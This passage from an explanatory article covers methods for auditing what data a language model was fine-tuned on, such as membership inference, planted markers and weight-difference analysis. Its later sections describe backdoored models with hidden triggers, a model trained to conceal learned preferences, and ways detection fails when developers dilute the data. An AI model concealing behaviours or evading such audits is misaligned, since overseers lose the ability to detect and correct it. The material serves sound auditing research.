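Many of these results were inflated because the outside texts were newer than the training texts. An article about a 2023 election can't be in the training data of a 2022 model, and anyone can tell this from the article alone. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) trained a simple classifier on word counts from WikiMIA, a popular test set of Wikipedia articles about events before and after models' training. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 without querying a language model. On a cleaner test set, made by randomly splitting a single collection into two groups, its AUC fell to 0.65.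 Adding information from the language model's outputs did not improve this significantly.

This makes some recent high scores hard to interpret. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses white-box access to measure attention, the strength with which a model links each token to the others. It reports an AUC of up to 0.996, but that score comes from WikiMIA. The method also outperformed others on the cleaner test set, so attention may carry real information about training, but the WikiMIA score is a poor measure of how much information it carries.

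In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA, an attack that needs much more computation, under controlled conditions. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design, each on a random half of a large collection of texts, so about half of the models train on any given text. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on that text looks more like the losses of the models that trained on it or those of the models that did not.

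Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models in each main attack. When the target model had trained on its data once, as is common in pre-training, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. In a separate test, the AUC was 0.744 for a small model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. Developers often repeat fine-tuning data, so the hospital's messages may be easier to detect than pre-training text. But the regulator would need a large set of similar messages to train its own reference models.

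Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false accusations when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose the regulator tests 10,000 messages, of which the hospital used 100. If the test flags half of those 100 and 1 per cent of the others, it flags 50 messages that the hospital used and 99 that it did not. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision fell substantially under such conditions for models that had not overfitted their data. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk. The regulator could use such a ranking to decide which messages to ask the hospital about first.

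### Fine-tuning a copy as a test

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) presents ADRA, a method that, unlike the tests above, changes the weights. It fine-tunes a copy of the model to reconstruct the candidate texts, on the theory that this is easier with texts the original model trained on.

The copy receives a candidate document's prefix and writes several suffixes. The auditor rewards each one according to how closely it matches the most similar text in a small pool, which contains the true suffix and some decoys from other candidates. Without the decoys, the reward could teach the copy the true suffix even if the original model had never trained on it. After many rounds of this reinforcement learning, the auditor samples new suffixes and measures how much of the true one they contain. A variant called ADRA+ includes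 the true suffix in the pool more often when an ordinary membership test suggests that the document was in the training data.

| Test set | Outside texts | AUC of ADRA+ | AUC of the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (OLMo 3) | Later papers | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| Books (Llama 2) | Later books | 0.784 | 0.736 |
| Wikipedia (Qwen2) | Article versions chosen to reduce date differences | 0.606 | 0.543 |

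ADRA+ beat the earlier methods on all three sets, so fine-tuning seems to bring out information that ordinary scores miss. But its two high results come from sets whose outside texts were written later, the flaw that inflated earlier results. On the set that reduces this problem, ADRA+ was only modestly better than guessing. Yin, Morris and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.984 for detecting whether a model had trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The outside texts in that test came from a Google model, so differences in style may account for some of the result.

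Maricato looked instead for a detail that belongs to one document. He chose 500 documents from the training data of the Pythia models, each with an email address or a telephone number. He gave the model the text just before this detail and sampled 32 continuations. He counted a document as leaking if the model produced the exact address or number after the document's own text but not after text from an unrelated document.

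The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, leaked the details of 83 documents, or 16.6 per cent. The rate was 35.8 per cent in code and similar files and 12.1 per cent in ordinary prose. The comparison with unrelated text rules out addresses that the model writes whatever the context, but not addresses that a reader could guess, such as a first name and surname at a company the document has just mentioned. To rule those out, the auditor would need controls from outside the training data. A random patient number would avoid the problem, because nobody could guess it from the message.

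### When a test finds nothing

In Maricato's experiment, the other 417 documents did not count as leaking, although all of them were in the training data. The Books3 study also found almost no memorization of most books, even in models whose developers had trained on the collection. So if the chatbot fails to complete the patient's message, the regulator still can't tell her that the hospital left it out of the training data.

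An extraction that fails with one procedure might succeed with another. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues extracted about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes. They also restricted sampling to the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a single unusual word or misspelling in the suffix can reduce the probability of the whole suffix to zero.

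Different methods also find different texts. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a text and how easily they could extract it. An auditor should therefore try both, but even two negative results would not clear the hospital. The conformal test also limits only how often the auditor makes a false claim, not how many training texts it misses.

### The argument that such tests prove nothing

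A positive result can also be challenged. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can determine the false-positive rate of such a test on a commercial model. To measure it directly, an auditor would have to train the same model many times without the patient's message and count how often the test was still positive. An outsider has neither the data nor the money to do this.

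Testing other texts as controls on the one existing model does not establish the false-positive rate for a particular document. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which a model trained without it would have a low loss half the time by luck, while the controls always have a high loss. The controls would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this text is one half.

An auditor can treat the candidate document as a random draw from a group of similar texts and see where it ranks among them. Such a group is hard to find. Later texts differ from the candidate in date. Texts from just before and just after the training cutoff are more alike, but they help only with documents from those few weeks, and the developer may have collected that source months before the cutoff.

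Unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, even though their author knows they were never online, because the final version is usually more polished and publishing it changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every copy of the novels from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because reviews and fan sites are full of Harry Potter.

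The developer can also challenge the test. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that such attacks often flag texts or images that merely resemble a training example. In court, the hospital could produce messages similar to the patient's that it never used in training, and show that the regulator's test flags them too.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues partly answer this by making a narrower claim. They count a text as being in the training data if a near-duplicate was there, so a positive result is about the wording, not a particular file. Their guarantee holds on average over candidates and controls drawn in the same way. It does not give the false-positive rate for one fixed text, which Zhang and colleagues ask for. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also accept that auditors can only do their best to find well-matched controls.

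The objection about published texts is weaker for the patient's private message, which has no reviews or fan sites. But her doctor may have copied her words into a referral letter. If the hospital trained on the letter, the test could be positive even though the message itself was left out.

Zhang and colleagues do accept word-for-word extraction as proof if the text is long and hard to guess and the prompt is short. Their rough estimate of the false-positive rate is

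number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

If a passage could plausibly continue in 10¹² equally likely ways and the auditor tries 1,000 prompts, the chance of producing the true continuation by luck is about one in a billion. A 50-token passage full of personal details has an enormous number of plausible continuations, although nobody can count them exactly. If the chatbot reproduced such a passage from the patient's message, the hospital could not plausibly attribute the match to chance.

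### Markers planted in advance

The owner of a text can avoid most of these problems by hiding a random marker in it before anyone collects it. A newspaper might pick one of 1,000 possible code numbers at random and put it in the invisible part of a web page. Later, it calculates a model's loss on all 1,000 numbers and ranks them. If a marker counts as detected when it is among the k lowest of M possible markers, then

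false-positive rate ≤ k / M

With k = 10 and M = 1,000, the rate is at most 1 per cent. This bound holds for any model and any training data, because a developer who never used the page has no information about which number the newspaper picked. It fails only if the marker gets into the training data some other way, such as through a quotation.

Mapmakers added fictitious streets to their maps to catch copyists. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested the same idea on a model with 1.3 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens of training data. They inserted a different made-up passage into each book, and the model was trained on each book twice. Passages that appeared 100 times in a book were undetectable. Passages of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, and the more surprising ones were easier to detect.

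Repeating a 100-token marker 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the collection studied. No author could print that much extra text, but a website could hide it in its code. Developers also routinely delete repeated text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying the wording of each copy to avoid this deletion, but acknowledges that a developer who knows about the markers could remove them.

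A marker can also be spread thinly over a whole dataset. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, chose 250 secret pairs of common words at random and had GPT-5 lightly rewrite 1,000 exam questions so that each pair appeared together more often. They then fine-tuned a model on the questions, had it generate 20,000 new ones, and checked whether the secret pairs appeared together more often than other pairs. They detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, without using the model's weights or probabilities. The method shows that a developer used the dataset, but not that the developer used any particular question.

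*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes inserting a few imperceptible sequences into single documents. Methods like this can't help the patient, because she has already sent her messages. A regulator that expected to audit the hospital could place random numbers in the HIV clinic's message system before the hospital collected its training data. The regulator would have to use each number several times, because Tan and colleagues found that models store little of a number that appears only once.

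## What does comparison with the base model reveal about the fine-tuning data?

The regulator can test the patient's message because she handed it over. It has no other messages from the hospital, but it can download the open-weight model the hospital started from. It can then subtract that base model's weights from the chatbot's to get the weight difference, which reflects only the fine-tuning.

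### A sum of many pushes

In the simplest kind of training, each fine-tuning example changes the weights in the direction opposite to its gradient, and the weight difference is the sum of these changes. The auditor can't split the sum into its parts, but can calculate how any text would change the base model's weights and check whether that change points the same way as the weight difference. The usual measure is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

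Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning changed them by (3, 1). Three texts would score as follows:

| Text | Push on the weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 |
| B | (0, 2) | 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2 |

Training on A or B would move the base model towards the chatbot, and training on C would move it away. The hospital is therefore more likely to have used texts like A than texts like C, but this doesn't show which texts it used. Three texts like A and one like B push the weights by a total of (6, 2), or (3, 1) if the training steps are half as large. A single text with a push of (3, 1) would produce the same difference.

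The individual updates to the weights would reveal much more about the data than their total over the whole training run, which is all the regulator has. In federated training, many users train a shared model on their own devices and send their gradients to a central server. *MineGrad* (2026) describes how the server can recover words of a user's text from the gradients of a small LoRA add-on.

### Public texts with the same effect

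In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris and colleagues present SELECT, which searches public text for documents that would change the base model in the same way as the secret data. In one test, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to sort AG News, a collection of news articles, into four topics. They then tried to find substitutes for those articles:

1. They took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia as the public corpus.
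2. They had the fine-tuned model label every passage with one of the four topics.
3. They mixed the base and fine-tuned weights in several proportions. These mixtures stand in for the versions of the model that existed during training, which the auditor doesn't have.
4. They calculated each passage's gradient at each mixture. To save memory, they used only the model's last layer and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
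5. They chose 1,000 passages one at a time, aiming for a total push along the weight difference.

Finally, they trained the base model on the chosen passages and tested it on real news articles.

The fifth step is included because the highest-scoring passages tend to resemble one another. Suppose the corpus in the two-weight example contains many copies of A and B. The four highest-scoring passages are all copies of A, and their total push of (8, 0) leaves the second weight unchanged. If the auditor instead keeps the direction of the total as close as possible to (3, 1), the choices are A, A, B and A. Their total is (6, 2), which has the same direction as (3, 1).

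Morris and colleagues' printed formula would not do this. It maximises the sum of the passages' scores, which is always largest for the passages with the highest individual scores. Their printed algorithm also adds the chosen passage's gradient to every candidate, but this raises all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Yet in the experiments, SELECT gave very different results from taking the highest scores, so the software probably compares directions or makes some other correction that the formula leaves out.

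The table shows the percentage of test items that the retrained models classified correctly. DBPedia contains factual articles in 14 classes, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews.

| Training texts | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 highest-scoring passages | 48.0 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| 1,000 random passages | 65.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| 1,000 passages chosen by SELECT | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
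| The true data (10,000 examples) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 80.9 |

Training on random passages worked fairly well on AG News because the fine-tuned model had labelled them, which made the training a form of distillation. SELECT closed about 64 per cent of the remaining gap to the true data on AG News, 41 per cent on DBPedia and 33 per cent on IMDB. Morris and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best version of each retrained model, and an auditor without any of the true data might not have one.

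They also fine-tuned two Llama models on passages from the web and then measured their perplexity, where lower is better. For the model with 3 billion weights, random passages gave 3.31, SELECT gave 2.30 and the true data gave 2.01. For the model with 1 billion, they gave 4.15, 2.61 and 2.15. A much simpler method, which picks the passages with the lowest perplexity and needs no gradients, gave 2.76 on the larger model and 2.63 on the smaller, where it nearly matched SELECT.

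The passages SELECT chose were not much closer to the true data than random ones. Morris and colleagues measured how far the meanings of one dataset's texts would have to shift to match the other's. On AG News, this distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for SELECT. When they used true examples instead in a separate check, it fell to 0.685. For both Llama models, SELECT reduced the distance only from 1.331 to 1.329. SELECT finds texts that have a similar effect in training, which need not be the original data. For the hospital's chatbot, it might return posts from a public health forum that would train a similar chatbot.

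The result also depends on the corpus. When Morris and colleagues searched film reviews for substitutes for AG News, accuracy was only 36.3 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for Wikipedia passages in the same experiment. When they mixed the true data into the corpus, selection improved as the share of true data grew. SELECT might therefore help to locate fine-tuning data that is already public, which the hospital's messages are not.

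### Estimating the mixture of topics

WARP uses the same kind of score to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each of several topics. The regulator could try it on the question about the HIV clinic, if it had sample messages from each clinic. Huang and colleagues start by mixing the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 proportions. At each mixture, they calculate how strongly each sample would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights:

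score = (push · v) / ‖v‖

Here v is the remaining difference between the mixture and the fine-tuned model, and ‖v‖ is its length. The scores at each mixture are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then averaged within each topic.

The simpler version of WARP averages these results over all the mixtures and converts them into shares:

share of topic k = exp(mₖ / τ) / Σ exp(mⱼ / τ)

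In this formula, mₖ is the average score of topic k, and τ (tau) is a setting, chosen by the auditor, that controls how strongly a higher score raises the estimated share. If texts A, B and C each stood for a topic, their scores of 6, 2 and −2 would become 1, 0.5 and 0 after rescaling. With τ = 1, the estimated shares would be about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. With τ = 0.25, topic A would get about 87 per cent.

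The other version replaces this formula with a small neural network. To train it, the auditor fine-tunes the base model many times on datasets with known proportions and records the resulting scores.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model, using four collections of text with three to ten classes each. They treated each class as a topic, even when the classes were star ratings in reviews. For each combination of base model and collection, they fine-tuned 40 models on different proportions of the classes. The table shows the average error per class, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

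| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, simple formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| The same network with real intermediate models | 0.074 | 0.121 |

Mixing the weights worked better than using models saved during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training takes a noisier path, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

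WARP did better than membership inference on average, but not consistently. The membership test counted how many samples in each class the model predicted much better after fine-tuning. It gave the smaller error in four of the eight combinations of model and text collection, including both with ten classes. The comparison somewhat favored the membership test, because Huang and colleagues set its threshold to the value that detected training examples most accurately, which an auditor would not know. The simple formula was also unreliable on GPT-2. When they trained the model longer on AG News, the formula's error rose to between 0.183 and 0.193, slightly worse than the 0.179 from guessing equal shares.

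The regulator would also have to get the labelled sample messages from the same hospital that is withholding its data. Both versions of WARP give every listed topic a share above zero, so if WARP put the HIV clinic's share at 3 per cent, the true figure could still be zero. To interpret the result, the regulator would need to run WARP on models it had trained without any HIV messages and see what share WARP gave the clinic.

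### Subject and size

Some methods use only the size and shape of the weight difference, not its direction. They work well with LoRA because developers often publish the LoRA add-on as a separate file. That file already contains the weight difference, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights.

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 LoRA adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets about medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text or creative writing. A simple classifier then predicted each adapter's subject after training only on adapters from other datasets. It was right 42 per cent of the time using the size and shape of the weight changes, 61 per cent using activations and 64 per cent using the text that the model wrote, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. After Rane accounted for each dataset having two adapters,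 the uncertainty range for the weight-based result was 19 to 64 per cent, so that result could be due to chance.

The outputs came from 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." The regulator may therefore learn more about the broad subject of the data by reading the chatbot's outputs than by measuring its weights. Rane's measurements left out the direction of the changes, which SELECT and WARP use, so the weights may contain more information about the subject than the 42 per cent reflects.

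The classifier identified a dataset much more accurately when it had been trained on add-ons from that dataset. Rane trained a third add-on for each of the 18 datasets, using a new sample, and the classifier matched every one to the right dataset. A regulator with a few suspected datasets could fine-tune the base model on each and check which result is most like the hospital's. The regulator would need to copy the hospital's settings closely. When Rane used larger add-ons than those in the classifier's training, the classifier labelled all five of the largest as medical, because their size alone had changed the measurements.

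The size of the weight changes can also reveal the number of training examples. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator that many people fine-tune on a few pictures of one person or in one style. With other settings fixed, fewer pictures produced larger weight changes, probably because the model overfits a small set faster.

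The DSiRe method describes the change in each layer by its singular values, which measure how strongly the change acts in each of its main directions. It compares these with the singular values of reference models trained on known numbers of pictures. For each layer, it finds the closest match and notes how many pictures that model was trained on. The most common number across the layers is its estimate.

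| Possible numbers of pictures | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69.3% | 0.36 pictures |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86.1% | 1.48 pictures |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 91.9% | 41.77 pictures |

These scores measure how well the method chooses from a short list of sizes, which is easier than finding an exact count. If the true number were 37, the closest possible answer would be 40. In *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights* (2025), Salama and colleagues report that DSiRe also works for other types of data, model designs and fine-tuning methods.

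A regulator could use such an estimate to check the hospital's claim about how many messages it used, if it could train reference models the same way. A small change in training can make the estimate less accurate. When Salama and colleagues added mirror images of the pictures to the training data, the share of correct answers in the middle row fell from 86.1 to 59.7 per cent.

### Generating text from the difference

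An auditor with both models can also compare their probabilities while generating text. Contrastive decoding favours words that fine-tuning made more likely. At each token, it uses the score

(1 + β) × log p(fine-tuned) − β × log p(base)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the token, and β (beta) sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose that after "The", both models give "first" a probability of 8 per cent, while "clinic" gets 4 per cent from the chatbot and 0.5 per cent from the base model. With β = 1, the score is the logarithm of p(fine-tuned)² / p(base). This ratio is 0.08 for "first" and 0.32 for "clinic". The chatbot alone would write "clinic" half as often as "first", but with the contrast it becomes four times as likely.

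Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used this method without knowing the subject of the fine-tuning in advance. They left out the chat template and gave the model either an empty prompt or one of the words "The", "In", "A" or "It". To avoid nonsense, they excluded any token less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's top choice. They generated 50 texts from each model. An AI model then summarised what the fine-tuning seemed to be about, and a separate run of the same AI model graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific planted facts, such as a drug name or a vote count, and a 5 required at least five.

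They tested four models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Other researchers had fine-tuned each model separately on five sets of made-up documents containing false claims, on subjects such as baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 combinations of model and document set. An earlier method that compares activations averaged 2.42 and mostly recovered only the general subject.

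The contrast with the base model accounted for part of this success. Without it, the average grade fell from 4.31 to 3.71 for the Gemma model with 1 billion weights, and from 3.49 to 1.82 for the Qwen model with 32 billion. But much of the larger model's fall came from the rule that excluded improbable tokens. With neither that rule nor the contrast, it scored 3.13, compared with 4.36 for the best settings that used the base model.

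The generated texts also gave a clue to the documents' origin. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared repeatedly, as a baking researcher in one set and a materials chemist in another. Claude Sonnet, the Anthropic model that wrote the documents, had reused the name across unrelated subjects. She appeared in 56.0 per cent of the documents about drug approval and 48.0 per cent of the texts generated from the models trained on them. For baking, she appeared in 0.5 per cent of the documents but 49 per cent of the generated texts. So if half of the texts generated from the hospital's chatbot mentioned HIV, the regulator could not conclude that half of the chatbot's training messages did.

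The method also worked on real datasets. Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on four public collections of reasoning problems. The summaries of the generated texts earned top grades for describing each collection's subject and format. When the training answers included written reasoning, the summaries omitted this in three of five cases.

These tests made recovery easier because the made-up documents repeated the same few facts. The names of doctors, clinics and common drugs would also recur in the hospital's messages. A detail that one patient mentioned once would be much harder to recover.

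In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the base and fine-tuned models without generating any text. They run both on ordinary web pages and record which tokens fine-tuning has made more likely, even on pages unrelated to the fine-tuning subject. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and code comments, they sorted these tokens into groups. One group was about baking, another was about programming, and a third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the fine-tuning documents.

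### When the comparison breaks down

If the developer never published the base model, the auditor can sometimes reconstruct it from several of its fine-tuned versions. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) introduces a method, Spectral DeTuning, for models fine-tuned with LoRA. A LoRA change has a much simpler structure than a full set of weights, so the method searches for a single set of base weights that leaves a simple change in every fine-tuned version. It recovered the base weights of Stable Diffusion almost exactly from five public LoRA models, and needed eight for a Mistral language model. Because it needs several fine-tuned versions, it would not help with a hospital that built only one chatbot on a private base model.

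The auditor also has to choose the right base. Suppose the hospital started from a medical chatbot that a company had fine-tuned from the open-weight model. If the regulator subtracts the original open-weight model's weights, the difference reflects both the company's data and the hospital's, and a large share of HIV-related text might have come from the company.

A long or intensive fine-tuning run makes the scores less reliable, because an example's gradient changes as the model learns. In the one-weight model from the first section, the gradient was −16 when the weight was 1, but the same example's gradient would be −9.6 after one step. In a large model, the gradient's direction can change too. SELECT and WARP approximate the path between the two models with mixtures of their weights. This approximation may be inaccurate if the developer trained the model in several stages with different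 goals. Huang and colleagues tested WARP only on small models with a single stage of fine-tuning, so this question remains open in their work.

The training algorithm can also change the weights in ways unrelated to any example. Weight decay, for instance, pulls all the weights towards zero. Morris and colleagues found that SELECT did slightly worse when the model's developer had used weight decay. SELECT still beat random selection with all three training algorithms they tried, including when they retrained with a different algorithm from the original.

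A developer can weaken the signal by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues tested mixtures with up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning documents. Their method picked out more relevant words than the earlier activation-based method at every proportion, but they say mixing makes the subject harder to detect. The hospital might mix in general text to keep the chatbot fluent and unintentionally make the regulator's work harder.

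None of these comparisons helps much with the pre-training data. The open-weight model began with random weights, which developers rarely publish. Even if the regulator had them, a model with random weights can't yet use language, so the weight updates calculated from it would be little help in working out how trillions of tokens later shaped the model.

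## Can the weights reveal a behaviour nobody disclosed?

Comparing the chatbot with its base model can show what the hospital's messages were about, but the regulator also wants to know whether the chatbot learned anything harmful from them. Suppose it discourages patients from seeking a second opinion, but only when they mention a rival hospital. The hospital hasn't disclosed this and may not know, because the chatbot could have learned it from a few doctors' replies. The regulator could ask thousands of questions about second opinions and miss the behaviour because none of them named the rival.

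To test search methods, researchers fine-tune a model to behave in some unusual way, then see whether an investigator can work out the hidden behaviour. The investigator is usually an AI agent, a language model that plans its own questions and uses other software.

### Traces in the activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even when the model reads about something else, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

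1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the passages.
3. Translate these averages into words.
4. Add them back to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see how its answers change.

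Averaging removes the changes that depend on the passage. Suppose fine-tuning changes two of the activations by (2, 1) in one passage, (2, −1) in another and (2, 0) in a third. The average is (2, 0), because fine-tuning added 2 to the first activation in every passage and its changes to the second cancelled out.

One way to translate the average is to apply the model's final calculation, which normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. Another method, Patchscope, worked better. It inserts the average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records the word the model produces. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, "Culinary" came first.

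Adding an average back to the activations is called steering. Minder and colleagues multiplied the average by the largest factor that still gave coherent text. When they steered a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice this way and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it generated text recommending high-growth stocks.

The tests covered 33 models, fine-tuned from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had trained on made-up documents containing false facts, and six on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Another six played a game in which the user guesses a secret word, and one favoured cats as a result of subliminal learning. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to identify the purpose of each fine-tuning, and another AI model graded its answer from 1 to 5. An answer generally had to identify the broad aim to earn a 2,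 and it had to include specific details to earn a 4.

| What the agent could use | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens therefore found the broad aim more than twice as often as the chat-only agent, and the details about 30 times as often. The second ratio is imprecise because the chat-only agent hardly ever found them.

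The lens performs less well when the auditor needs exact facts. Brzozowski and colleagues' contrastive decoding outperformed it on 19 of 20 models and took an average of 17 seconds per model, compared with 48 minutes for the lens.

### Why real models may show less

Minder and colleagues warn that their models are probably too easy a test. Every document used to fine-tune the baking model was about baking, so the model could reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this explanation, they took the part of three models' activations that lay along the average difference from the base model and replaced it with the base model's values. All three models then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well, and two predicted ordinary web text better, so the trace was largely a form of overfitting.

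Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace that fine-tuning left. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding 4,000 weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so part of the trace may have disappeared because there was less to detect. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

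The hospital's data is somewhere between these cases. All the messages are medical, so the lens might well show that the chatbot was trained on medicine, which the regulator already knows. If only a few messages discouraged second opinions, they would probably leave a much weaker trace.

An imperfect choice of base model may matter less. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chatbots with the original pre-trained model instead of the chatbot that was fine-tuned. The difference then included all the chat training, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

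Kocher and colleagues, who compare the two models' output scores on web pages, tried a harder case, a copy of a model built for a 2025 contest between auditors with and without the training data. The model had learned 52 supposed preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and was then trained further to conceal them. One was for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong.

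Among the 50 or so words whose scores had risen most consistently, Kocher and colleagues found words related to at least a third of the 52 preferences, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". On Spanish text, the method also picked out colours, matching a preference about colour words in Spanish answers. However, the researchers already had the list of preferences. An auditor without the list who saw only "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but would still have to find out how the model behaved when it came up.

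### The main directions of the weight difference

An auditor can also examine the weight difference without running either model on any text. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, or matrix, and so does the difference between the base model's and the fine-tuned model's versions. Any such matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern of incoming activations, v, and adds another pattern, u, to the output. The singular value σ gives the part's strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. For example, suppose fine-tuning makes a layer add 4 times its first input to its first output and 0.1 times its second input to its second output. When both inputs are 1, the outputs change by 4 and 0.1, so the first part accounts for nearly all of the change.

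Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices in every layer. They ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded how closely its activations matched each pattern. They then flagged any input that produced a match outside the normal range. Across nine set-ups with backdoored models, this method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the inputs containing the trigger, with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent.

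They also proved a limit on false alarms. By the same ranking argument as for matched controls, if the auditor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum or minimum for a given pattern is 2/n. For t patterns together,

false-positive rate ≤ about 2t / n

A model with 32 layers would have 32 × 40 = 1,280 patterns, so guaranteeing a rate below 1 per cent would take about 256,000 conversations. The real rate can be much lower because one unusual conversation may set new records for many patterns at once, and the formula counts each record separately.

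This kind of monitoring works only when somebody sends the trigger. It could flag the first patient who mentions the rival hospital, but it would not warn the regulator beforehand. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan looked at which texts matched each pattern most strongly. In popular chat models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, they found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed the OLMo findings by checking its public fine-tuning data.

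They also tried the method without a base model, by splitting up the fine-tuned weights. This version detected backdoors perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others, so an auditor who has only the fine-tuned weights can't rely on it.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same models. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The hidden behaviours included a fixed reply, a favourite topic and a negative view of one person. The best method translated the main directions of the weight difference into words, allowing for how the model's later layers would transform them. In 11 of 12 settings, its first ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour.

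That score shows which method gives the best clues, but not whether an auditor would recognise them, because the researchers chose the words to look for in advance. Every method also failed on some of the models the researchers built to evade detection, so an auditor should use more than one method.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One weight-based method had seemed good at finding triggers, but it ranked them just as highly in the control models. It was detecting words from the fine-tuning data, whether or not they set off a hidden behaviour. If the method flagged the rival hospital's name, the regulator would still have to ask the chatbot questions containing that name and see how it responded.

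### Training a model to describe its own changes

The methods above give the auditor words or patterns to interpret. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which instead makes the fine-tuned model output a description in plain English.

They fine-tuned a base model in 4,760 different ways. Each version worked one topic, such as basketball, into its answers, but only when the user's message began with a particular code. They used 4,660 versions to train a single LoRA add-on, which they adjusted to minimise

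average over versions of −log p(correct topic, given the question "What topic were you trained on?")

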